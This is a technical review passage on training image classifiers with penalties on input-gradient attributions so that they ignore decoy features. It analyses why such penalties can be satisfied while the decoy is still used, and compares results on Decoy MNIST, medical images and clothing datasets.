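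## When the penalty is satisfied and the decoy is still used

The input gradient describes only the effect of very small input changes, so a network can fully satisfy the penalty on it and still use the swatch to predict the digit, for example through a simple function of the swatch's shade.

### A staircase on Decoy MNIST

The training swatches have ten shades, 255, 230, 205 and so on down to 30, one for each digit from 0 to 9. A network can recover the shade by summing the 64 pixels in the four corners and dividing by 16, because the three corners without the swatch are nearly always black. Suppose it computes each digit's logit from the shade alone. The logit is 10 if the shade is within 10 levels of that digit's training shade, then falls linearly to 0 over the next 5 levels and stays there. The table shows what happens between the shades for 3 and 4.

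| Shade | Logit of 3 | Logit of 4 | Change in the logit of 3 per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 (training shade of 3) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 172 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 168 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 155 (training shade of 4) | 0 | 10 | 0 |

At shade 180, the network gives the digit 3 a probability of 99.96%, so the cross-entropy is about 0.0004. Every logit is flat there, so the gradient at every swatch pixel is exactly zero. The same is true at the other nine training shades. The explanation penalty is therefore zero for any λ, although the network uses only the swatch and would score about 10% on the randomized test set.

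A network can compute this function with eighteen ReLU units, two for each of the nine ramps between neighboring shades. The network that Ross and colleagues trained has 50 units in its first layer.

The loophole comes from measuring the gradient only at the training images. Measuring it at slightly altered images would not reveal the problem, because the gradient stays at zero when the shade changes by less than 10 levels. Replacing the swatch of a 3 with the swatch of a 7 would reveal it, because the prediction would change to 7. Integrated Gradients would also reveal it, since its path from a black image to the actual one crosses the ramps. Contextual decomposition would too, because the units in this example receive no input from the rest of the image, so the swatch's β equals the whole logit.

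### Why training usually avoids the staircase

The network of Ross and colleagues recovered to about 96%, so it did not learn the staircase. Weight decay is one likely reason. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) analyzes networks with one input, one hidden layer of ReLUs and an unlimited number of units. It shows that penalizing the size of the weights amounts to penalizing

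max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

The integral adds up all changes in the function's slope, so a function that repeatedly bends up and down is expensive.

In Decoy MNIST, if the network outputs the digit as a number, the straight line (255 − s)/25 gives the digit for each shade s. Its slope is −0.04 everywhere, and its value on this measure is 0.08. A staircase with ramps 5 levels wide has a slope of −0.2 on each ramp. The slope changes by 0.2 at both the start and end of each ramp, so the nine ramps total 3.6, or 45 times the line's value. Wider ramps reduce the total, but any function that fits all ten digits and is flat at each training shade has a value of at least 0.72, nine times the line's.

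Weight decay alone would not discourage a network from using the swatch, because the straight line needs only small weights. The gradient penalty rules out the straight line, and weight decay penalizes the large weights that the staircase needs. Together they can make using the digit's shape the way to classify the images with the lowest total penalty. This would explain why Ghitu and colleagues found earlier penalties so sensitive to the amount of weight decay.

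An image has 784 inputs instead of one. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Willett and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to many inputs, where the size of the weights depends on a more complicated measure of how sharply the function bends. This analysis also covers only networks with a single hidden layer, so it does not show how large the weights must be to produce a staircase in the deeper networks that researchers usually train.

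Training can favor smooth functions even without weight decay. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) connects smoothness to flat minima, which are solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. A short calculation shows the connection. Let W be the weights of the first layer and g the derivative of the output with respect to Wx. The gradient with respect to the weights is gxᵀ, and the gradient with respect to the input is Wᵀg. It follows that

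‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖∇_W f‖ / ‖x‖.

If the output hardly responds to changes in the first-layer weights, it also hardly responds to small changes in the input. But this inequality limits the gradient only at the training images, where the staircase's gradient is already zero. To rule out the staircase, the output must also be smooth between the training shades.

*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) proves that flat minima limit how much a ReLU network can bend, and that the strength of this limit depends on where the bend lies relative to the training data. As the title indicates, this smoothness helps less as the number of input dimensions grows, so it is a doubtful safeguard for images.

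How smooth a network has to be depends on the decoy. Suppose the gradient with respect to the shade is zero at two neighboring training shades, 25 levels apart, and changes by at most M per level. The most the output can rise between them is

M · 12.5² ≈ 156M,

which happens if the slope increases steadily up to the midpoint and then decreases steadily. For a logit to rise by 10, M must be at least 0.064. A network smoother than this cannot use the swatch to separate neighboring digits by that margin, provided that the gradient penalty has reached zero. A rougher network can.

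### Two theorems about zero gradients

Heo and colleagues study the same problem with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Their functions have two inputs, a relevant feature x₁ and a decoy x₂. The correlation between the function's values at two points x and x̃ is

k(x, x̃) = exp(−½ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)²/θᵢ²).

The length scale θᵢ determines how quickly the function can change along feature i. Function values at points one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and those at points three apart have a correlation of 0.01, so a long length scale means a smooth function. The researchers give each 1/θᵢ² a Gamma distribution with mean α/β instead of fixing the length scales, so a small α/β makes smooth functions more likely.

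To represent a perfect gradient penalty, they add an observation at every training point that the derivative with respect to x₂ is zero. A Gaussian process can include such observations exactly, because differentiation is a linear operation. Theorem 1 then states that

f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂) ≥ (2δα/β) · Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵),

where Θ gives only the order of magnitude. The function can still change when the decoy changes by δ, even though its gradient is zero at every training point. To make the bound small, α/β has to be small. In their conference slides, Heo and colleagues conclude that a function must be smooth for a penalty on local explanations to work globally.

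The researchers point out that in practice, one can't smooth a neural network's function along the decoy and leave it free to vary along the relevant feature, though this is possible in principle, because weight decay smooths the whole function. Strong smoothing can therefore make the relevant feature harder to use.

Theorem 2 covers robust training, which keeps the prediction error low when the decoy changes. It uses a quantity called coverage, C. An input counts as covered if its loss is below a small threshold, and C is the largest distance along x₂ from any input to the nearest covered one. The theorem states that

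|f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂)| ≤ 2C · (α/β) · δ_max · f_max,

where δ_max is the largest distance along x₂ from any input to the nearest training point, and f_max is the largest value of the function. Better robust training reduces C, which lowers the bound without requiring a smoother function.

The proofs are less general than the statements suggest. The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that x₂ is much farther from every training value than δ, so it does not describe what happens when the decoy moves away from a training image. The symbol Θ hides factors that depend on the labels, including their signs. If all labels are zero, for example, the fitted function is zero everywhere and the decoy has no effect. The proof also averages over the length scales but treats certain coefficients as constants, although they depend on the length scales. In Theorem 2, perfect coverage makes the bound exactly zero,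 but a covered input need only have a small loss, so its output can still vary slightly.

Neither theorem is about neural networks, but an appendix considers a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. If the gradient at a training image is zero, the active units' contributions to it cancel. A larger change to the decoy can switch some units on and others off so that the contributions no longer cancel, which is how the staircase works. The researchers state that the change in output is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Their derivation supports this only as an upper limit, but it does explain how weight decay helps.

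They also trained a small network with a gradient penalty on data with two features. Without weight decay, its decision boundary ran parallel to the decoy's axis near every training point and curved elsewhere. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary, and robust training produced a nearly straight one without weight decay.

### A decoy that fills half the image

Heo and colleagues then tested these ideas on their half-image version of Decoy MNIST. Its decoy always indicates a wrong digit at test time, so a network that followed only the decoy would score 0%.

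They compared the gradient penalty with training on altered decoys. For an image x with label y and mask m, robust training adds the term

max ℓ(f(x + m⊙ε), y)

to the loss, where ℓ is the prediction error and no entry of ε may exceed a limit κ. The maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so the researchers approximated it in two ways. Adversarial search takes seven steps, each in a direction that increases the prediction error, and keeps every pixel within the limit. Interval bounds start with the range of values each masked pixel may take and calculate, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each logit. Training then uses the lowest possible logit for the correct digit and the highest possible logits for the others. These ranges become too wide to be useful in large networks.

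Robust training can rule out the staircase if κ is large enough. With a limit below 10 levels, the altered swatches stay on the flat steps, so the network remains correct. Above 12.5 levels, the ranges of neighboring digits overlap, and the shade no longer reliably identifies every digit. At 112.5 levels, the swatches of all ten digits can reach the same shade, 142.5, so a network that used only the swatch could not tell any of them apart.

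The table gives the average accuracy over three runs on the half-image decoy, along with the accuracy for the worst digit.

| Training | Average | Worst digit |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 15.1% | 10.5% |
| Contextual decomposition | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| Random noise | 29.5% | 19.5% |
| Adversarial search | 67.6% | 51.4% |
| Interval bounds | 68.1% | 47.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Adversarial search and gradient penalty | 96.9% | 95.8% |
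| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 96.9% | 95.0% |

Neither the gradient penalty nor robust training alone eliminated the model's reliance on the decoy, but combining them nearly did. The gradient penalty's 72.5% accuracy may also be a favorable figure, since its accuracy ranged from 39.2% to 64.1% in a separate test that varied λ from 5 to 1000. The researchers also tuned weight decay between 0.0001 and 10 for the gradient penalty, while the other methods used the value that worked best without any penalty. The comparison with contextual decomposition was therefore uneven in weight decay, which the theorems suggest is important.

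To understand why combining methods helped, Heo and colleagues measured the size of the gradient on the decoy half of the training images, and its ratio to the gradient on the digit half.

| Training | Gradient on the decoy (median) | Ratio of decoy to digit (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 0.0023 | 0.26 |
| Interval bounds | 6.7 | 0.05 |

The gradient penalty made the network almost insensitive to small changes in the decoy, but the low gradient and fairly high ratio imply that it was also insensitive to small changes in the digit. Heo and colleagues attribute this to excessive smoothing, since the easiest way to reduce the gradient on the decoy may be to reduce it everywhere. Interval bounds preserved the network's sensitivity to the digit but did not fully suppress the decoy. The researchers suspect the decoy still had an effect because it has so many pixels, each of which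 reveals the label. The combined method had low values on both measures.

This diagnosis is plausible but incomplete. The size of a gradient depends on the scale of the network's outputs, so 0.0023 and 6.7 are not directly comparable. The ratio does not depend on that scale. It was five times lower with interval bounds, but accuracy was slightly lower too, so gradients at the training images were a poor guide to accuracy even in this comparison. The network may have made its remaining errors under the gradient penalty because it still followed the decoy or because it recognized digits poorly. Counting how often its wrong answers matched the decoy's digit would distinguish these causes.

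An experiment with photographs of plant leaves shows more clearly the effect of larger changes in the irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues added increasingly strong noise to the backgrounds of the test images. The table gives accuracy for the worse of the two classes.

| Training | Noise 1 | Noise 10 | Noise 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 43.5% | 38.1% | 22.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 66.1% | 53.4% | 34.8% |
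| Adversarial search and gradient penalty | 67.2% | 60.6% | 50.8% |

The gradient penalty did about as well as the combined method with weak noise but was 16 points behind with the strongest noise. One would expect this pattern from a penalty that controls the response to small changes.

On the skin-lesion dataset, networks evidently still relied on the colored patches even after robust training. A network trained with adversarial search correctly classified 99.0% of benign images with patches, but only 62.2% when the researchers painted over the patches with an average color. Accuracy fell less for a network trained with interval bounds, from 98.5% to 81.6%, although both results varied by about 17 points between runs. Adversarial search had probably failed to find the most harmful changes.

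### Penalizing the largest gradient nearby

The method of Ghitu and colleagues, "robustly right for the right reasons", targets the gap between the training images directly. For each training image, it minimizes

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x + m⊙ξ)‖,

where the maximum covers all changes ξ smaller than a limit ε. The gradient on the decoy now has to be small at the training image and throughout a neighborhood around it, while the gradient elsewhere in the image remains free. The loss has no weight-decay term.

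In the staircase example, the penalty would become positive once the neighborhood allowed the shade to change by more than 10 levels, because the neighborhood would include part of a ramp. A network could still avoid the penalty with narrower ramps. But if the neighborhood extends at least 12.5 levels in both directions, adjacent ranges meet and leave no room for a ramp.

A penalty over a neighborhood can guarantee a limit on reliance that a penalty at a single point cannot. If the gradient on the masked pixels never exceeds δ in the neighborhood, then changing those pixels by at most ε changes the output by at most δε, because the total change is the sum of many small changes, each at most δ times the distance moved. Ghitu and colleagues state a weaker bound, δε(1 + ε/2). Their proof assumes that a small gradient implies a small second derivative, which is false for a function with many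 tiny, rapid waves. Their conclusion still holds because the simpler argument gives a tighter bound.

Finding the largest gradient exactly is impractical, so they propose three approximations.

- Random sampling tries several random changes to the masked pixels and keeps the worst one.
- Adversarial search repeatedly changes the masked pixels in the direction that makes the result worse.
- The certified version uses interval arithmetic to calculate a range that is certain to contain every gradient in the neighborhood.

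Random sampling and adversarial search can miss the worst case, so they can underestimate the penalty. The certified version can only overestimate it.

The objective limits the size of the gradient, but the formulas for these approximations measure only how much the gradient differs from its value at the training image. If a network's output is a linear function of the swatch's shade, the gradient is the same everywhere, so this measure would be zero even if the network relied entirely on the swatch. Limiting the largest gradient therefore also requires a penalty on the gradient at the training image.

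Ghitu and colleagues tested the method on Decoy MNIST with corner swatches and on several other datasets. Decoy DERM adds a colored patch to the corner of skin-lesion images. Decoy IMDB adds "spielberg" to positive film reviews and "jonah" to negative ones during training, then inserts one of the two words at random during testing. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group of test examples. The third row shows the method Heo and colleagues proposed, which combines interval bounds on the output with the gradient penalty, and the last three rows show the new method.

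| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | Decoy IMDB | Skin lesions | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 22.4% | 48.4% | 0.1% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4% | 68.3% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 88.1% | 70.1% | – | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Random sampling | 88.9% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Adversarial search | 89.5% | 70.5% | 83.0% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
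| Certified | 94.7% | 78.1% | – | 71.5% | 82.3% |

Every version of the new method did better than the ordinary gradient penalty on every dataset in the table. Some of the differences are uncertain, since the random-sampling result on leaves varied by 29 points between runs. The certified version's advantage is clearest on Decoy MNIST, where its results varied by only 0.4 points. The researchers did not report results for the certified version on text.

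They also calculated how much the gradient could vary when the masked pixels changed. The average width of this range on Decoy MNIST was as follows.

| Training | Swatch pixels | Other pixels |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 497 | 332 |
| Gradient penalty | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| Adversarial search | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| Certified | 0.9 | 39.4 |

The ordinary gradient penalty reduced the range for the whole image, including the digit. The certified version reduced it further for the swatch but much less for the digit. Heo and colleagues found something similar on the half-image decoy. The ordinary penalty had a more extreme effect on the skin-lesion dataset, where the range was about 0.002 for both the patches and the rest of the image. That network had become insensitive to almost everything, and its average accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 82.0% without a penalty.

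The certified version reached its Decoy MNIST result without weight decay, and adding some hardly changed its accuracy. This suggests that controlling the gradient across a neighborhood can replace general smoothing. However, its accuracy fell rapidly when the researchers changed the number of layers, even though the range of gradients on the swatch stayed close to zero, so low sensitivity to the decoy does not ensure that a network learns the digits.

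### How much a recovery depends on smoothness

Heo and colleagues' experiments with different settings show that the gradient penalty and adversarial search each achieve little without the other. The table gives accuracy on the half-image decoy for several penalty strengths and several limits on the changes the search may make.

| Gradient penalty, λ | Limit on changes | Average accuracy | Worst digit |
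|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 67.6% | 51.4% |
| 0.0001 | 3 | 75.5% | 57.2% |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 59.5% | 40.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 96.9% | 95.8% |

The last two rows use the same attribution, mask and λ. Their accuracy differs by 37 points because only the last row includes training on large changes to the decoy. If a successful run validated the input gradient as an attribution method, the unsuccessful run would count against it, even though both runs calculate the gradient in the same way.

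The same applies to other attributions. The penalty on contextual decomposition was useless on this decoy by itself, but combining it with adversarial search raised accuracy from 67.6% to 84.8%. For Integrated Gradients, accuracy was 26.7% with the penalty alone and 80.5% with adversarial search added. Both attributions are less local than the input gradient and would detect the staircase, yet their penalties still had to be combined with adversarial search, which involves no attribution.

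More recent evidence shows that lowering attributions outside the relevant area can have little effect on a model's behavior. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed items of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added three kinds of decoy: a colored patch, a matching background or a color tint. They penalized the share of the gradient outside the clothing. Attribution penalties increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images with randomized decoys by at most 1.6 points. Training on images that showed only the clothing raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

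Unlike that of Ross and colleagues, their penalty normalizes each map. A network can therefore reduce the share of the gradient on a decoy by becoming more sensitive to the clothing, without becoming less sensitive to the decoy. Shrinking all the gradients together does not lower the penalty, so it does not encourage the general smoothing that may have helped on Decoy MNIST. The average gains include results for weak decoys, which left little to correct, but Dembinsky and colleagues also found that attribution penalties helped less, and less consistently, when the decoys were strong.

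A recovery on Decoy MNIST with the ordinary gradient penalty is thus joint evidence that the gradient described how the network responded to small changes in the swatch and that the network was smooth enough for this to carry over to large ones. The staircase has only the first property. Its gradient of zero is a correct derivative, but it doesn't prove that the network ignores the swatch. To find out how much of a recovery is due to smoothness, researchers have to repeat the training with the same attribution and mask while varying weight decay, as Ghitu and colleagues did.

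## What attribution maps show after training

After training a network with a penalty on input gradients, researchers can explain it with Grad-CAM, LIME or any other method that played no part in the training. If the network has stopped using the decoy, faithful maps from any of these methods should give the decoy low scores. Researchers can also check whether the maps and the network's accuracy improve together.

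### Wrong-reason scores on Decoy MNIST

Friedrich and colleagues made this comparison with a wrong-reason score, the share of masked decoy pixels that an attribution map marks as important. For an image X with mask M and attribution a, the score is

WR(X, M) = Σᵢ Mᵢ · b(norm⁺(a(X)))ᵢ / Σᵢ Mᵢ.

The function norm⁺ ignores negative attributions and rescales the positive ones to between 0 and 1. The function b then sets every value above a chosen threshold to 1 and every other value to 0. A swatch has 16 pixels, so a score of 25% means four of them exceeded the threshold.

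The table gives accuracy on the randomized test set and the wrong-reason score for four attribution methods, averaged over five runs. In the paper's tables, "IG" stands for input gradients, though in many other papers it means Integrated Gradients.

| Training | Accuracy | Input gradients | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 23.1% | 41.3% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
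| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 11.9% | 21.0% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| Penalty on influence functions | 99.1% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 15.2% | 37.7% |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 97.1% | 15.0% | 6.8% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| Reward for attention to the digit | 96.6% | 21.9% | 40.3% | 46.8% | 53.8% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 7.3% | 19.0% | 14.7% | 36.9% |

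The network with the gradient penalty was as accurate as one trained without a decoy, and its input gradients never marked the swatch. But Grad-CAM still marked about two of the 16 swatch pixels on average, and LIME about five. The penalty on Grad-CAM nearly cleared the swatch from the Grad-CAM maps but left a score of 11.9% for input gradients.

Friedrich and colleagues conclude from other explanation methods that the model "still relies on wrong reasons." They consider neither a low score for the penalized method nor recovered accuracy a suitable sign that the decoy has lost its influence. They recommend penalizing several attributions at once. Penalizing both input gradients and Grad-CAM lowered the Grad-CAM score to 3.1% and kept accuracy at 98.1%, but the LIME score fell only to 29.6%.

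### Remaining reliance or false alarms

The same numbers could also mean that the network has stopped using the swatch and the remaining scores are errors of the other attribution methods. The LIME scores favor this explanation. Friedrich and colleagues tried 22 corrections on Decoy MNIST, alone or in combination, and the LIME score never fell below 27%. It was 36.9% even for the network trained on counterexamples, whose training included many images where the swatch was useless. They acknowledge that the reliability of the attribution methods is in question because combined penalties did not bring every score to zero.

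Grad-CAM can mark the corners by mistake because each cell in its map responds to a large area of the image. The network has two convolutional layers with 5×5 filters, each followed by pooling. If the pooling halves the resolution, as is usual, the last convolutional layer has 8×8 cells, and each cell responds to an area of 14×14 pixels. Grad-CAM stretches this grid over the whole image, so the corner cell ends up on top of the swatch. But about half of the area that the cell responds to lies inside the box that contains the digit, so the digit can give the corner a high score.

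The normalization can also create a false alarm. Suppose a penalty reduces the attribution of a swatch pixel from 0.9 to 0.004, and that of the strongest digit pixel from 1 to 0.01. After rescaling, the swatch pixel falls only from 0.9 to 0.4, so it still counts as important at a threshold of 0.3, although its raw attribution is 225 times smaller. The normalization can also hide reliance on the swatch. If the swatch pixel stays at 0.9 and the strongest digit pixel rises from 1 to 10, the swatch pixel's rescaled value drops to 0.09, below the threshold.

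Ignoring negative attributions also hides reliance on the swatch. If an image of a 3 carries the swatch for 8, a network that uses the swatch should assign a lower probability to 3 because of it. A faithful map for the 3 would give the swatch negative values, which the score leaves out.

To decide between the two explanations, researchers could keep the digit fixed, give the swatch each of its ten shades, and record how much the logits change. If they hardly change, Grad-CAM and LIME are wrongly attributing importance to the swatch. If they change substantially, the zero for input gradients is misleading, as in the staircase example. The network's accuracy already shows that the swatch rarely causes errors, but the swatch could still have smaller effects on the logits. Friedrich and colleagues also do not report wrong-reason scores for a network trained with random swatches only, which would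 be a useful comparison.

### Recovered accuracy with unchanged maps

The false-alarm explanation is harder to apply when training rewards attention to the digit. Friedrich and colleagues used a version of HINT that rewards high Grad-CAM scores on the digit but does not penalize them on the swatch. It recovered 17.7 of the 19.9 points of accuracy lost to the decoy. Yet the wrong-reason scores barely improved, and the score for Grad-CAM, the attribution method used in the reward, worsened from 38.7% to 46.8%.

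These maps may be correct. Suppose the swatch raises the logit of a wrong digit by 3. If the digit's shape gives the right answer a lead of 2, the swatch changes the prediction. If training on the reward increases that lead to 8, the prediction stays correct, but the swatch still adds 3 to the wrong logit, so a faithful map would continue to mark it.

The results on Decoy FashionMNIST fit this account. Clothing is harder to recognize than digits, so its shape favors the right answer by a smaller margin. The same reward left accuracy at 58.2% on this dataset, compared with 58.3% without correction. If the network had stopped using the swatch, accuracy should have risen here too. The result is only suggestive, because the reward may have worked differently on the two datasets.

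Lower wrong-reason scores did not reliably go with higher accuracy either. On Decoy MNIST, adding the Grad-CAM penalty to the reward cut the score for input gradients from 21.9% to 1.0% and the score for Grad-CAM from 46.8% to 3.0%. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.6%. On Decoy FashionMNIST, a developer who chose between two networks by their maps would have picked the less accurate one:

| Training on Decoy FashionMNIST | Accuracy | Input gradients | Grad-CAM |
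|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 78.6% | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Counterexamples | 87.7% | 8.1% | 24.4% |

The network trained with the Grad-CAM penalty reached only 90.2% accuracy on its own training images, even though the answer could still be read from the swatch. The penalty had probably made it harder for the network to learn anything, so the swatch may not be why it lost accuracy. A map that avoids the decoy is not evidence that the network has learned the intended task.

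### Counting crosses

The swatch is a small, separate part of the image, so a mask can mark all of it. Medical images are often harder to mask, because a difference between hospitals or machines can affect the whole picture. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) studied both situations in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They started from the common assumption that when a network generalizes well, its maps concentrate on the relevant region.

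Their masks mark the relevant region instead of the decoy. They used them to train ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers, in several ways:

- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the relevant region in every training image. The network then takes its test on ordinary images.
- Activation matching presents each image with and without the shuffling and penalizes the difference between the network's internal activations.
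- Adversarial training adds a second network that tries to tell from those activations whether the image was shuffled. The main network learns to make this impossible.
- Gradient penalties discourage large input gradients outside the relevant region. One of them, GradMask, uses the gradient of the difference between the two classes' logits.

To score a map, Viviano and colleagues selected as many of its strongest pixels as the mask contains. They then divided the number of pixels in both the selection and the mask by the number in at least one of them. If a share s of the selected pixels lies inside the mask, this overlap is s/(2 − s), so an overlap of 0.40 means that about 57% of the selected pixels are inside the mask. The overlap measures plausibility. It also depends on the size of the mask. For example, randomly chosen pixels would have an overlap of about one third with a mask that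 covers half the image.

The first task was artificial. A network trained on 500 images had to tell whether an image contained one cross or two. Each image also had a small box in a bottom corner. In training, the box was on the left when there was one cross and on the right when there were two, and at test time the sides were reversed. A network that classified images by the box's position would get every test image wrong.

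The ordinary network followed the box. Activation matching and adversarial training taught the network to count crosses and moved its maps away from the box. The two gradient penalties also moved the maps and kept the network from following the box, but their training was unstable and never reached the best accuracy. Across individual runs, networks with better maps generally made better predictions.

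Masked training was the exception even here. Its maps still gave importance to the box, although the network was never trained on images with an intact box and generalized to the reversed test images.

The maps may again be right, because removing the box could change the output even though moving it does not. Filters that detect the edges of a cross can also respond to the edges of a box. ResNet-18 averages its final features over all positions, so a box on the left has nearly the same effect as a box on the right. Every image contains one box, so this effect is about the same for both classes and causes few errors. The reversed test set measures only the effect of moving the box.

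### Chest X-rays

Viviano and colleagues then trained a network to recognize an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from two collections, PadChest and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Of the patients with the condition, 90% came from PadChest in the training data, but 90% came from the NIH in the validation and test data. The mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image, because earlier networks had apparently used the patients' shoulders to identify the source.

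The table shows ranking accuracy, which is how often the network ranks an image with the condition above one without it (guessing gives 0.5). The other columns show the overlap between the mask and three kinds of map, all averaged over ten runs.

| Training, enlarged heart | Ranking accuracy | Input gradients | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
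| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Adversarial training | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With activation matching and GradMask, both the maps and the predictions improved, although the gains in ranking accuracy were no larger than the variation between runs. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues scored below the ordinary network. Masked training had the best average ranking accuracy, but the overlap did not consistently improve, and the average map put even more weight on the shoulders than before.

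When the researchers drew patients equally from both collections, an ordinary network reached a ranking accuracy of 0.93. Its overlap was between 0.42 and 0.49, well below that of activation matching in the table. The two accuracies are not strictly comparable because the test images were different, but a network can evidently recognize an enlarged heart without a high overlap. GradMask increased the overlap on these balanced data too, with almost no change in ranking accuracy (0.94).

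The second medical task was to recognize pneumonia, and the misleading cue was whether the X-ray was taken through the chest from the front or from the back. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases were X-rayed from the same direction, and at test time the relation was reversed. The masks were boxes around the areas of the lungs that indicate pneumonia.

| Training, pneumonia | Ranking accuracy | Input gradients | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
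|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Masked training | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Activation matching | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial training | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A ranking accuracy of 0.20 is far below guessing, so the ordinary network must have followed the view. Activation matching raised ranking accuracy the most, to 0.68, while the overlap fell for all three kinds of map. GradMask produced the most plausible input gradients, but its ranking accuracy was 0.49, no better than guessing. The rise from 0.20 is still a change in behavior, one we would expect from a network that no longer follows the view but has learned little about pneumonia.

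Viviano and colleagues conclude that attribution maps are a doubtful way to diagnose whether a network has learned misleading features. They suggest that the cause of poor generalization may not always be confined to a specific part of the image. The view changes how the lungs, shoulders and torso look, so its effects also appear inside the boxes. A convolutional network also applies filters it learned inside the boxes to the rest of the image, which would explain why maps still highlight areas outside them.

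The maps may have described the network correctly even though overlap was only weakly connected to accuracy. Overlap compares a map with human-annotated boxes, and a network may use areas outside them. An ordinary network trained without the misleading correlation reached an accuracy of 0.76, yet its overlap was at most 0.17 and around 70% or more of its strongest pixels were outside the boxes. Occlusion, which measures the effect of changing the image, also agreed with the two gradient-based maps that activation matching had not moved the network toward the boxes. The mismatch is therefore more likely to be between the network and the boxes than between the network and the maps.

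The gain on pneumonia also depended on how the researchers chose the settings. They tuned each method on validation images in which the correlation was reversed. When they gave the validation images the same correlation as the training images and fixed the penalty weight at 1, activation matching scored 0.33 on the test images and the ordinary network scored 0.37. Masked training, which has no such weight, scored 0.43. Viviano and colleagues caution that their datasets were small, the shifts between training and test data were large, and the only real images they tested were medical.

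### Three decoys and four training objectives

Neither study measures a penalty's effect on the map separately from its effect on the network's use of the decoy. Dembinsky and colleagues designed their experiment to measure both, using images of clothing on photographic backgrounds. The decoy (a patch, a background or a tint) matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. In the randomized test set, it matched the label in 10% of images, the rate expected by chance with ten classes.

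They compared four additions to the ordinary loss, all of which use a mask of the clothing:

| Objective | What it adds to training | Uses an attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Classify the clothing on a plain background | No |
| Uncertainty | Give all classes equal probability when the clothing is hidden | No |
| Invariance | Reduce the share of the gradient outside the clothing | Yes |
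| Alignment | Make the gradient map similar to the mask | Yes |

In the earlier results, invariance and alignment increased attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency produced the accuracy gain of up to 4.8 points. The researchers chose the weight of each objective by accuracy on the randomized test set, which favors every method, so 1.6 points, if anything, overstates the accuracy gain from the attribution penalties.

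To see what the networks relied on, Dembinsky and colleagues tested them on images that contained only the clothing and on images that contained only the decoy, then subtracted the decoy-only accuracy from the clothing-only accuracy. A positive difference indicates that the network relied more on the clothing. For a ResNet-18 without correction, the difference was negative for patches at every strength, even when the patch matched the label only half the time. For backgrounds and tints, it became negative as the decoy grew more reliable.

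Sufficiency shifted the networks toward the clothing most consistently, and raised accuracy most clearly, when the decoy was a patch or a highly reliable background. A plain background removes both decoys and leaves the clothing intact, but it cannot fully remove a tint, which also colors the clothing. The gains on tints were smaller and less consistent. Invariance and alignment came closer to sufficiency there, but their effects were still modest.

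The clothing-only test favors sufficiency because its images, like those used in the training, show clothing on a plain background of average color. Some of the improvement may come from practice with such images. Accuracy on the randomized test set does not have this problem, because those images look like ordinary training images.

A decoy-only image tests what the network predicts from the decoy alone, which may differ from the decoy's influence when the image also shows clothing. Swapping the decoy but keeping the clothing would measure that influence directly.

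The researchers applied six attribution methods to each network. The training objectives that used an attribution penalized input gradients. Maps improved most for input gradients and two closely related methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. Improvements were weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which estimates each image patch's contribution by hiding many combinations of patches. Friedrich and colleagues found the same pattern on Decoy MNIST, where a penalty mainly removed the decoy from the maps of the attribution method it used.

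Sufficiency changed the maps only modestly, even where it changed the networks' behavior most. Dembinsky and colleagues connect the reverse case, in which the maps improved but behavior changed little, to earlier evidence that attribution maps can change considerably while predictions barely do. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people optimize it directly.

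### More plausible maps with lower fidelity

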